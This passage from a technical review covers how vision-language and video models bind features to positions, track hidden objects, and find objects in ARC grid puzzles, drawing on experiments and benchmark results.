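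A further experiment tested whether the index is independent of content. Assouel and colleagues took the keys that the language model computes for the image patches and found the average difference between two positions:

d = mean(k_B − k_A)

They averaged over images with different objects in those places, so d should contain very little information about any particular colour or shape. They added d to the keys at position A, subtracted it from the keys at position B, and asked the model for the colour of the shape at A. If the swap works, the model should give the colour of the object at B. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28, depending on the pair of positions, and far less effective in earlier layers.

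This resembles the attention addresses that Sabri and colleagues found in image encoders, which also separate objects by location. But here the intervention changed the model's answer, not just where one head attended.

Assouel and colleagues then compared scenes of varied objects with scenes of objects that shared features. In the 3 × 3 grids, the varied scenes had nine colours and nine shapes, while the others had all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. The formula for triplets gives 0 for the varied scenes and 36 for the others. The model's activations contained weaker position information in the scenes with shared features.

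To test whether this weakness caused errors, the researchers replaced the activations at the last word, in layer 18, with an average from varied scenes in which the missing object was in the same place. The figures are the model's accuracy at naming the missing object:

| Grid | Varied objects | Shared features | Shared features, position replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
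| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement closed about half the gap in both grids. This is good evidence that poor position information causes some of the errors, although supplying the right position might also help with errors that have other causes. The experimenters had to know where the missing object was, so the method is not a practical remedy. The rest of the gap is unexplained, and Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the position information. All of these results come from one model.

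### Drawing lines across the image

If crowding causes the errors, dividing a picture into smaller parts should reduce them. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four strips, and told the model to scan them in order. The table shows average results without and with this change.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL |
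|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat shapes (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting, flat shapes (%) | 12.0 → 38.8 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 5.8 → 40.8 |
| Counting, photographs (%) | 29.8 → 35.7 | 2.1 → 6.4 | 29.2 → 31.7 | 18.9 → 17.3 |
| Description, flat shapes (errors per scene) | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |

The search score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on pictures with the target and accuracy on pictures without it. A model that always answers "absent" gets zero, which is why Llama 4's score is so low. With the lines, most of the other scores improved, but Llama 4 described scenes less accurately and Qwen2.5-VL became slightly worse at counting in photographs.

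Adding lines to the image helped GPT-4o more than asking it to think step by step about the unchanged image, on all four kinds of task in the study. Izadi and colleagues conclude that text alone cannot repair features the model has already mixed up.

Further tests on GPT-4o suggest that the numbered lines do more than reduce interference. Numbered strips raised its counting accuracy from 16.9% to 31.6%, but the same lines without numbers raised it only to 19.1%. Both versions divide the objects equally well, so most of the improvement came from the numbers, which probably helped the model keep its place. The numbers hardly mattered in the search task, where GPT-4o scored 0.70 with unnumbered strips, 0.73 with numbered strips, and 0.76 with vertical columns.

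Qwen2.5-VL's counting results are also uneven. With the lines, it was right on 45%, 59% and 77% of flat scenes with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but on only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. This pattern could arise if the model treated the four strips as holding equal numbers of objects, because its answers would then always be multiples of four. Its 41% accuracy on scenes with ten objects doesn't fit this explanation, but the uneven results still make it doubtful that the lines simply improved the model's counting.

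### Pointing to one object at a time

A model can also divide the work itself by writing down each object's coordinates before it answers, which is called pointing. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied pointing in Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to point. The training rewards correct coordinates but does not directly control where the model attends, so the model could in principle write them without attending to one object at a time.

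To check, the researchers calculated the average location of the model's attention as it wrote each pair of coordinates, much as Sabri and colleagues did for their attention addresses, but using only the strongest attention values. This average location moved from object to object along with the text, most closely in layer 19. Replacing the attention for one object with the attention for another also changed the model's coordinates most when done in that layer. Much of this effect came from a small group of heads in the layer, which the researchers named search heads.

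These replacements also showed that the model keeps some record of how far it has got, as well as moving from the current object to its neighbour. Suppose it would normally point to A early in the sequence and to B later. When the experimenters gave it B's attention map at A's turn, it went on to the object after B and skipped those in between. When they gave it A's map at B's turn, it continued with B and the objects after it instead of starting again from A.

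The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL either to answer directly or to point first. In the search task, each training scene had 50 objects, including at most one target. Both versions became nearly perfect on these scenes. But when scenes contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that pointed still did well. The version that answered directly had apparently learned a pattern in the training scenes instead of how to search. After training, the pointing version also gave the target more attention and the distractors much less.

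For counting, the training scenes had up to 10 objects and the test scenes had 11 to 15. The version that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy on the test scenes, while the pointing version still did well. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect on perception, because the direct version was never trained on answers above 10. The pointing version numbered each object as it went, so it could copy the last number as the total.

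Another version tests this explanation by keeping the numbered descriptions but replacing the coordinates with dots. It performed worse than the version with coordinates, so numbering does not explain the whole benefit. Writing the coordinates after each description instead of before it was also less effective, so selecting a location before describing what is there seems to matter. This fits the finding by Assouel and colleagues that models use position to retrieve features.

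In photographs, pointing helped the model count larger groups of objects, but both versions had difficulty even with the numbers they had seen in training. The method also required thousands of training examples with the coordinates of every object, which would be hard to provide for every kind of visual question.

### Frontier models on simple pictures

The models in most of these experiments are now old or small. Newer ones do much better on simple questions, but not reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is, which requires a model to bind colours to letters and letters to places.

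The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all versions in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

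Models do much worse on a harder set of pictures. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly on their own. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. It also had the highest score on counting, but that was only 27.5%, compared with its 84.0% on questions that required following a line.

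Both groups chose questions partly because models had failed on them. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, and Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. The scores therefore do not measure how often models fail on everyday pictures. Neither test systematically varies how many features the objects share, so the scores also cannot be used to work out how much of the remaining error comes from interference.

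In one of the counting questions, the picture contains 106 rings of the target colour among rings of other colours. In three tries each, four models gave answers from 16 to 171, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. A model can pick out the right rings by colour alone, without combining features, and it could make such errors just by losing track of which rings it has already counted.

### Counting from memory

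A model can also miscount because it relies on what it has learned about a familiar object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to give the usual number when someone has altered the picture to show a different number. For example, a model may answer that a dog shown with five legs has four.

Su and colleagues give a similar example from reading. A speech bubble in a comic contains the misspelled word "cirto", and the context suggests "grito", Spanish for "shout". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the word three times each, and all 12 answers were "grito". Su and colleagues call this error "prior substitution" but did not measure how common it is.

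This is a different failure from mixing up features. The dog may be the only object in the picture, which leaves no other object's features to interfere. The wrong answer can also be predicted from general knowledge, whereas a binding error depends on what else is in the scene. For instance, a model is likely to report a yellow X by mistake only if the picture contains something yellow and something shaped like an X. Memory cannot explain the results of Campbell and colleagues either, because random coloured shapes have no usual number for a model to remember.

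Changing the picture should also affect the two causes differently. Showing the dog alone, without the crowded scene around it, should reduce interference from its surroundings but leave the expectation of four legs. Replacing the dog with an unfamiliar five-legged creature in the same scene should remove that expectation but not the interference.

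## Tracking one object through motion and occlusion

In a video, a model has to separate the objects in each frame, as it would in a single picture, and also work out which object is which from one frame to the next. If a red car drives behind a lorry and a red car comes out on the other side, a viewer has to decide whether it is the same car. Individuation therefore includes identity over time. It also depends on object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

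### An experiment with infants

Psychologists test object permanence in infants with the violation-of-expectation method. They show an infant a possible event and a similar but impossible one, and measure how long the infant looks at each. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, they infer that the infant expected something else.

In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants were used to it. They then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full half-circle, as if the box were no longer there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to that movement.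 This suggests that they represented the hidden box and expected it to block the screen.

Infants can also look longer at an event for simpler reasons, such as preferring larger movements. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, note that familiarizing the infants first reduces this problem somewhat.

### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

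A network has no looking time, so researchers use its prediction error instead and call it surprise. Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network that learns from unlabelled videos by filling in hidden regions. It predicts the embeddings of those regions rather than their pixels. In the test, the hidden part is the future:

Sₜ = ‖p(f(past)) − g(future)‖₁

"Past" is a short run of frames starting at time t, and "future" is the frames that follow. The encoder f turns the past into embeddings, which the predictor p uses to predict the embeddings of the future. A second encoder g, whose weights are a running average of f's, computes the actual embeddings of the future. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual embeddings. For each matched pair of clips, the network passes if its average surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so random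 guessing would score 50% on average.

On pairs that tested permanence, surprise averaged about 0.56 and was only 0.0078 higher on average for the impossible clip than for the matching possible one. Surprise varied more than that across the possible clips, with a standard deviation of 0.0157, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. Without matched pairs, these differences between scenes could hide the effect of the impossible event.

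V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in *IntPhys* (2018), a set of simulated clips in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump to another place. It scored 66% on GRASP, which has simulated clips covering ten physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which has real videos. A network that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. The researchers chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each principle, so these figures are each model's best results.

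Smaller versions of V-JEPA averaged 85.7% on object permanence in IntPhys, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks, but showed no reliable gain on solidity or collisions. Even training on just 128 hours of video was enough to score above 70% on each IntPhys principle. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. These results are evidence about what can be learned from video, but they don't establish how infants acquire the same ability.

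V-JEPA also matched or beat people on IntPhys when judging single clips, but people did not do especially well. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), they misjudged permanence on 18% of clips when the impossible event was visible and on 30% when it happened behind a screen. For continuity of motion, the error rates were 28% and 47%. *IntPhys* suggests that people took shortcuts, such as checking whether a clip began and ended with the same number of objects. With that shortcut, they would miss an object that disappeared and came back.

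### A harder test and newer video models

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods of occlusion. Its clips come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick in the way or is clear. In the two possible clips, the ball changes course when there is a brick and goes straight when there isn't. The two impossible clips reverse these outcomes, so a model can't identify them from the ball's course alone.

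| Model | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos, 4B version | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| People | – | 96.44 | 92.44 |

Three people rated the plausibility of each clip on its own, and the majority rating counted. The predictive networks stayed close to chance even when they had the easier task of comparing two matched clips. Their low scores may partly reflect short memory, since V-JEPA processes three or four seconds at a time and the clips last about ten. Even a network that has learned object permanence cannot use information from frames before its current window.

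Later work has not closed this gap for V-JEPA 2. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) raised its IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3% by training it further on simple rendered scenes. The retrained network scored only 51.2% to 54.2% on IntPhys 2.

In newer tests, video generators must produce the event themselves. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed 150 kinds of animated scene, some modelled on Baillargeon's experiments. In one scene, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and reopen. To show each object in its original box, a model must keep track of which object is which.

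Twenty people compared clips from 14 models in pairs without knowing which model had produced each one. A model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on such scenes ranked third, with a rating of 1679.5, behind two commercial systems tied at 1723.6. Training evidently helps, but the ratings are relative, so they do not show how often even the best model gets the physics right.

### Hidden objects in multimodal language models

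Researchers can simply ask vision-language models, also called multimodal language models, where a hidden object is. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, gave 230 models 1,503 questions on 12 abilities. One type of permanence question uses a video of a ball hidden under one of several cups, which someone then shuffles. These are results for two of the abilities:

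| Model | Finding where one object ends and another begins (%) | Permanence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.17 | 52.86 |
| GPT-o1 | 78.84 | 57.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.87 | 32.19 |
| InternVL3-78B | 81.18 | 74.14 |
| People | 85.71 | 88.10 |

The models performed near or slightly above human level on boundaries but did worse on permanence, so dividing a visible scene and keeping track of a hidden object appear to be separate abilities. However, the cups task also tests tracking, so a model could fail it by losing track of the ball's cup during the shuffle, even if it correctly represents the ball as still existing.

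To check whether correct answers came from shortcuts, Li and colleagues altered 45 questions to reverse the right answer while keeping the wording the same. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they relied on familiar patterns. Others showed the reverse, and almost none did equally well on both. The 45 pairs covered various abilities, so they do not show how much shortcuts contributed to the permanence scores. Describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised average accuracy by more than six points, so some errors came from models failing to apply knowledge they had.

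All of these models are now old. In *KidVis* (2026), a test of six visual skills expected of six-year-olds, GPT-4o averaged 40.05 out of 100 and the later GPT-5 averaged 67.33. Basic vision has improved considerably, but these averages don't show how much object permanence has improved.

### Slots that follow objects

Slot-based networks can represent identity over time more directly. For each new frame of a video, the network starts from the previous frame's slots instead of random ones. A slot that represented the red car produces a query that matches the car's patches, so the network tends to assign those patches to the same slot again. If this happens in every frame, one slot represents the car throughout the video.

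This can fail when the car's appearance changes. *Dual-State Slot Attention*, by Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), attributes the problem to conflicting demands on each slot. A slot must reflect that the car has turned or entered a shadow to rebuild the current frame, but it should stay stable through such changes so that it can be matched to the same car in the next frame. If it changes too much, another slot may match the car better and take it over, an error known as slot swapping.

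Occlusion causes further trouble because of how slot attention normalizes its weights. Suppose the car is hidden, and its slot gets only a 0.05 share of every patch while another slot gets 0.9. Slot attention divides each slot's shares by their total, which gives both slots the same weights. The car's slot then receives a full-strength update from patches that belong to other things.

Tran and colleagues therefore multiply each normalized weight by the square root of the original share. In this example, that shrinks the update to the hidden car's slot to √0.05, or about 22% of full strength, and the other slot's update to about 95%.

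They also split each slot into a local state ℓ, which describes the object's current appearance, and an identity state e, which is meant to keep what lasts:

qₜ = eₜ₋₁ + T(ℓₜ₋₁, Xₜ)

eₜ = GRU(ℓₜ, qₜ)

For each frame t, the small transformer T uses the set of patch embeddings Xₜ to update the old local state. The model adds the result to the old identity state to form the query qₜ, which slot attention uses to compute the new local state ℓₜ. A gated recurrent unit then controls how much of ℓₜ enters the identity state.

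One part of the training rewards local states that can rebuild the frame. Another rewards identity states that stay similar for the same slot from frame to frame and differ from those of other slots. The researchers block this second signal from changing the local states. Without the block, the ARI fell from 68.6 to 56.9 on MOVi-C. They compute the score over whole videos, so slot swaps lower it. The next comparison uses the same dataset:

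| Version | ARI | Foreground ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 53.3 | 65.5 |
| Weaker updates for poorly matching slots | 71.2 | 57.6 |
| Separate local and identity states | 57.7 | 70.2 |
| Both changes | 68.6 | 67.6 |

Separating appearance from identity raised both scores by four to five points. Most of the larger rise in ARI came from weakening the updates, which on its own lowered the foreground score.

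Tran and colleagues also selected 53 clips in which an object disappears completely and later returns. Their network had an ARI of 71.3, compared with 69.1 and 47.4 for two earlier methods. Its 2.2-point lead over the better one is uncertain because its ARI on the full dataset had a standard deviation of 9.1 across training runs. Its lead in foreground ARI, 70.1 against 65.0, is more convincing because that score varied less.

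The identity state is also trained to help rebuild the frame, so it contains information about lasting appearance, which two identical cars share. If both cars go behind a lorry, the network can tell them apart only by their paths. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects and long occlusions remain difficult.

### Predicting motion without keeping the object

A network might pass violation-of-expectation tests without representing a lasting object. It could learn that motion that stops at one edge of a screen usually resumes at the other edge a moment later. Its prediction error would then rise when nothing reappeared, even if it kept no record of the object that went behind the screen.

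Changing the object behind the screen would expose this shortcut, since the motion could continue as expected even though the object had changed. On related tests, V-JEPA reliably detected changes of shape in IntPhys but did no better than untrained networks at detecting changes of colour in GRASP.

A model's signal can also rise after an impossible event for a simpler reason, which is that more objects are in view. *GEOPHYS* (2026) uses clips in which one object goes behind a screen and two come out. Both its model-based measure and a brain signal recorded from adults rose after the extra object appeared. Both also increase with the number of objects, so the rise may partly reflect seeing two objects instead of one.

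Xie and Alanwar tested more directly what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a hidden region. They rendered scenes in which a moving ball either continues or vanishes, and hid the region where the two versions differ. The predictor had to fill in this region, and they compared its prediction ẑ with the encoder's embeddings of both versions:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. In the ViT-H version of V-JEPA 2, e was positive in 92% of 60 scenes when the ball had just disappeared, and in none of them 0.27 seconds later. Results were better for a stationary ball, with e positive in an average of 41% of scenes from about half a second onwards. Copying the last visible embeddings would have kept e positive in 97% to 98% of scenes.

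The encoder's embeddings contained information that the predictor didn't use. After a box closed over the ball, a probe could still decode the box's contents from the embeddings with 91% to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. The same kind of probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second. Rutar and colleagues argue that benchmarks that test object abilities in isolation can miss this kind of failure, in which a system has the abilities but doesn't combine them.

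The predictor retained some information about the ball. Its output stayed measurably closer to the version with the ball than when no ball had ever appeared, but the difference was too small to change the outcome of the comparison. The result also depends on how much of the scene is visible. When the experimenters hid 90% of the surroundings, as in V-JEPA 2's own training, the ViT-H version kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. With the surroundings visible, it may fill the gap from neighbouring patches instead of using earlier frames. All of these scenes came from one simple renderer, so the failure may not extend to real footage.

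This network scored 84.2% on IntPhys even though it lost the ball so quickly. To find out what a high score depends on, Xie and Alanwar trained copies of the predictor on rendered scenes in which objects moved normally, stood still or jumped to a random place in every frame. They calculated IntPhys scores in two ways, using either two past frames or the lowest surprise across several different counts of past frames. The last column shows how often the prediction favoured the version with the ball 1.07 seconds after it disappeared.

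| Training scenes | IntPhys, two past frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest surprise (%) | Moving ball kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.2 | 70.0 | 3 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3 | 93.3 | 88 |
| Objects stand still | 93.8 | 90.6 | 18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 58 |

Training on stationary objects gave nearly the best IntPhys score with two past frames, yet the predictor usually lost track of the moving ball. Even training on objects that jumped at random raised the score. A high IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a network keeps a representation of a hidden object. The score in the last column also depends on more than object permanence. It rose from 3% to 58% after training on scenes with no lasting objects, perhaps because the network had learned the renderer's style.

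Even a network that keeps track of some hidden objects can have trouble when their container moves. Cosmos predicts the next part of a video from what came before. Xie and Alanwar tested it on clips in which a box closed over a ball and reopened 2.13 seconds later. They compared the likelihood Cosmos assigned to the ball being present with the likelihood it assigned after a clip in which the ball had left the picture. The first was higher in 87% of scenes when the box stayed still but in only 23% when it moved, so the test showed no sign that Cosmos predicts that a ball will travel with its container.

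## How input format affects finding objects in ARC grids

Grid puzzles avoid most of the difficulties of video. The original ARC puzzles have no motion or image-quality problems, so if a solver has trouble with the objects, the cause must be the format of its input or how it processes that input.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC in 2019 to test how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, usually written as the digits 0 to 9. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In one puzzle, the solver recolours grey shapes according to whether they cover two, three or four cells. In another, red shapes move up until they touch blue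 ones.

Chollet meant ARC puzzles to require only core knowledge. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) focuses on one part of that knowledge, which Chollet calls object cohesion. This is the ability to divide a grid into zones, and into objects by continuous colour or by contact. Chollet offers colour and contact as alternatives, so the solver has to work out which one a puzzle needs.

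### One grid, three counts

The choice of criterion can change the number of objects even in a tiny grid. Here 0 is the background:

```
3 3 0 0
3 3 0 0
0 0 3 0
0 0 0 5
```

A connected component is a set of cells in which each can be reached from any other by steps between neighbours. The count depends on which cells are neighbours:

| Two cells are neighbours if they | Objects |
|---|---|
| share an edge and a colour | 3: the block of four 3s, the single 3 and the 5 |
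| share an edge or a corner, and a colour | 2: all five 3s, and the 5 |
| share an edge or a corner, whatever their colours | 1: all six coloured cells |

Ignoring colour while still requiring a shared edge gives three objects again, because the 5 touches the single 3 only at a corner.

A procedure called flood fill finds the components under any of these definitions:

1. Go through the grid in reading order until you reach a coloured cell that has no label.
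2. Give it a new label and put it on a list.
3. Take a cell off the list. Give the same label to each of its neighbours that has none, and add those neighbours to the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list is empty, then return to step 1.

When cells must share an edge and a colour to be grouped, the procedure starts at the top left corner, spreads to the other three cells of the block and stops. It then finds the single 3, which has only background beside it, and finally the 5. Each cell joins the list at most once and has at most eight neighbours, so a full 30 by 30 grid takes at most 7,200 comparisons.

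The same choice applies to the background. In this grid, the 0s form two separate regions if connected cells must share an edge, but one region if corners count. If corners count for both the 3s and the 0s, the shape and the background cross at a single point. This matters in puzzles about enclosed areas. Four cells in a diamond around an empty centre form one outline if corners count, but they enclose the centre only if corners don't also count for the background.

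No fixed rule for grouping cells into objects suits every puzzle. If two grey shapes of two cells each touch at a corner in the recolouring puzzle, a solver that treats corner contact as a connection merges them into one shape of four cells and gives it the wrong colour. Grouping by colour fails on an example from *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A two-by-two block in the corner of the grid has three cells of one colour and one yellow cell, whose position shows how far to rotate a green shape elsewhere. A solver that separates colours splits the block in two and may miss that the yellow cell marks one of the block's corners.

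Flood fill can't join the two visible ends of a bar that passes behind another shape. A solver can try several definitions of an object and keep the one that lets a simple rule explain all the example pairs. But finding the objects then becomes part of finding the rule, so the solver can't always do one before the other.

### What happens when a grid becomes text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. If every cell and every line break is one token, the cell in row r and column c of a grid W cells wide has the position

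p = r(W + 1) + c

counting from zero. Cells that are side by side are one token apart, while cells that are one above the other are W + 1 apart. In a grid 30 cells wide, that is 31 tokens. A horizontal bar of ten cells is ten tokens in a row. Turned upright, the same bar is ten single tokens scattered over a stretch of 280.

The number of tokens between vertically adjacent cells depends on the width of the grid. The distance may be 31 tokens in one puzzle and 11 in another, and it can differ between the input and output grids of the same puzzle. Attention can compare tokens at any distance, but the model has to work out the width to decide which cells touch. Most language models also let each token draw only on earlier ones, so the model processes the top of a vertical bar before it has any information about the rest.

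Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 50 easy ARC puzzles. It solved 5 when the digits ran together and 11 when separators divided the cells. Separators put vertical neighbours about twice as far apart in the text, so distance was evidently not the main obstacle in this comparison. The separators likely helped because the model's software otherwise merges runs of digits into longer tokens, which hides the individual cells.

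To test the effect of direction, Xu and colleagues rotated puzzles by 90 degrees, which makes horizontal objects vertical and vice versa but keeps the objects and the logic of the rule intact. GPT-4 did significantly worse when the objects were vertical, though a person looking at the grid would hardly notice the difference.

The order in which a model writes its answer also matters. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to add a mirror image to one side of a small grid. GPT-4o succeeded in 28% of cases when the mirror image went on the right and 13% when it went on the left. When it goes on the left, the model has to write each row of the mirror image before the matching row of the original.

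### Giving a language model the objects

If objects are hard for a model to find in text, another program could find them first. Xu and colleagues used ARGA, an earlier puzzle solver, to turn each grid into a graph of its objects, then gave GPT-4 a text version of the graph. GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 puzzles this way, compared with 13 using the best plain text format.

The choice of puzzles favoured this method, because Xu and colleagues selected the 50 from those that ARGA could already solve, so ARGA's way of dividing a grid suited them. The gain might be smaller on puzzles that need a different division. GPT-4 also failed on 27 puzzles with the objects supplied, so finding objects was not its only problem. The count of correct answers may even overstate its ability, since it explained the steps correctly for only 3 of the 13 puzzles it solved from plain text.

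Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o's ability to read a grid separately from its ability to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle used a single operation, such as moving a shape. GPT-4o solved 13% of the moving puzzles, but when asked about the same test grids, it always gave their size correctly and located the shape's corners with 91% accuracy. Being able to find the shape was therefore usually not enough for it to work out or carry out the move.

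They then described the grids in words, using coordinates. The table shows how many puzzles of each kind GPT-4o solved:

| Operation | Grid of numbers (%) | Coordinates in words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Move a shape | 13 | 53 |
| Copy a shape | 15 | 40 |
| Mirror the grid | 12 | 30 |
| Change a shape's colour | 98 | 99 |
| Fill an enclosed area | 96 | 72 |
| Build a large grid from copies of a small one | 2 | 4 |

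Coordinates let a solver move a shape by addition, which may explain the large gain. But they make enclosed areas harder to spot, because the solver has to reconstruct the outline to know what is inside. A format that helps with one rule can therefore make another harder to apply.

Adding images did not help GPT-4o solve ARC puzzles. Out of 100 puzzles, it solved 19 from text alone, 16 from text and images together, and at most one from images alone. For a model with weak vision, the text format loses less information than the image encoder does.

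### Building two dimensions into the network

A network trained for grids can receive the row and column of every cell directly. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) first tried an ordinary vision transformer in which each cell was one patch. They trained a separate network for each of 400 puzzles, on a million generated examples per puzzle, but the networks got only 18% of the test grids right.

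Lack of practice can't explain this result. The network numbered the cells in a single sequence, much like text, and many of its answers were the wrong size. In one case it produced 19 cells instead of 20. Li and colleagues therefore padded all grids to a common size, added markers for the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and built each cell's position code from two parts:

E(x, y) = [s(x), s(y)]

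The function s turns a coordinate into a list of sines and cosines. Two cells in the same column share half their code, whatever the width of the grid. With these changes, accuracy rose to 66%.

The final version, ViTARC, reached 75%. It also used the relative positions of cells and a code based on the objects found by an automatic segmentation program. The last nine-point gain therefore reflects both the object codes and the better position information, and it is much smaller than the 48 points gained from the two-dimensional layout.

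Each of these networks was trained on a single rule, so none had to infer a new one from a few examples. Hu, Cy and colleagues made this objection in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* and built VARC, a network that attempts new puzzles. It treats a puzzle as image translation, predicting the colour of every location in the output from the input picture.

VARC enlarges each grid by a random whole-number factor, places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels, and cuts the canvas into patches of two by two pixels. Each patch can have at least 10,000 different contents, compared with only ten for a patch of one cell. Hu and colleagues argue that this variety discourages memorization. After training on 400 puzzles, the network trains for about 70 seconds more on the examples of each new puzzle and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. It then makes predictions for 510 different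 placements and keeps the most common answers.

The next table shows the effect of adding these features one at a time. Accuracy is the share of new puzzles for which one of two answers was right.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Patches numbered in one sequence | 26.8 |
| Separate codes for row and column | 32.8 |
| Relative positions in two dimensions | 43.0 |
| Patches of two by two pixels | 45.4 |
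| Random placement | 48.3 |
| Random enlargement | 54.5 |

Giving the patches two-dimensional positions initially raised accuracy by about 16 points. But when Hu and colleagues removed these positions from the finished network and went back to numbering the patches in sequence, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. The network had apparently learned much of the same structure from the varied placements and sizes.

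A combination of several such networks scored 60.4%, close to the average person's 60.2%. Hu and colleagues did not give the network a list of objects or a segmentation, so a solver can do well using spatial structure alone. Spatial structure isn't essential, though, since Hu and colleagues also list a system built on the language model Grok-4 that scored 79.6% on the first version of ARC.

### Describing the picture before finding the rule

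Wang and colleagues made the broader claim that most failures on ARC-style puzzles come from poor perception rather than poor reasoning. They tested this in two stages. A vision-language model first described each image separately, so it couldn't compare images to find the rule. A model then solved the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC, a set with smaller grids, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, a set of line drawings. The clearest result came from ACRE, where the solver sees which objects make a board light up and then judges new combinations. LLaVA-1.5, a weak open model, scored 22% in one stage and 34.5% with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it scored 82.5%, close to the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone. This suggests that LLaVA-1.5 could do most of the reasoning on ACRE once it had an accurate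 description of each picture.

The evidence from grids is weaker. Wang and colleagues read the models' explanations for 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

| Mini-ARC outcome | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning error | 5 | 13 |
| Correct | 6 | 13 |

Perception errors fell by 15, but correct answers rose by only 7 and reasoning errors rose by 8. A model that misreads a picture may also be unable to find the rule, but this method counts such a failure only as a perception error. The count of 39 perception errors therefore overstates how many puzzles better perception would have solved.

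Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better perception, because the descriptions contain no comparisons between images. But the descriptions also put the contents into words, which language models may handle better than pictures, and give the model more text to work with. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 had already solved 35 of 149 Mini-ARC puzzles (23.5%) from plain text, a slightly higher rate than GPT-4o achieved with images and descriptions, although the prompts differed. A plain grid of numbers may already contain much of the information that the descriptions supplied.

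### Perception in ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to the original puzzles, consists of games. The player receives a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and no instructions. It has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it, over several levels of increasing difficulty. The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

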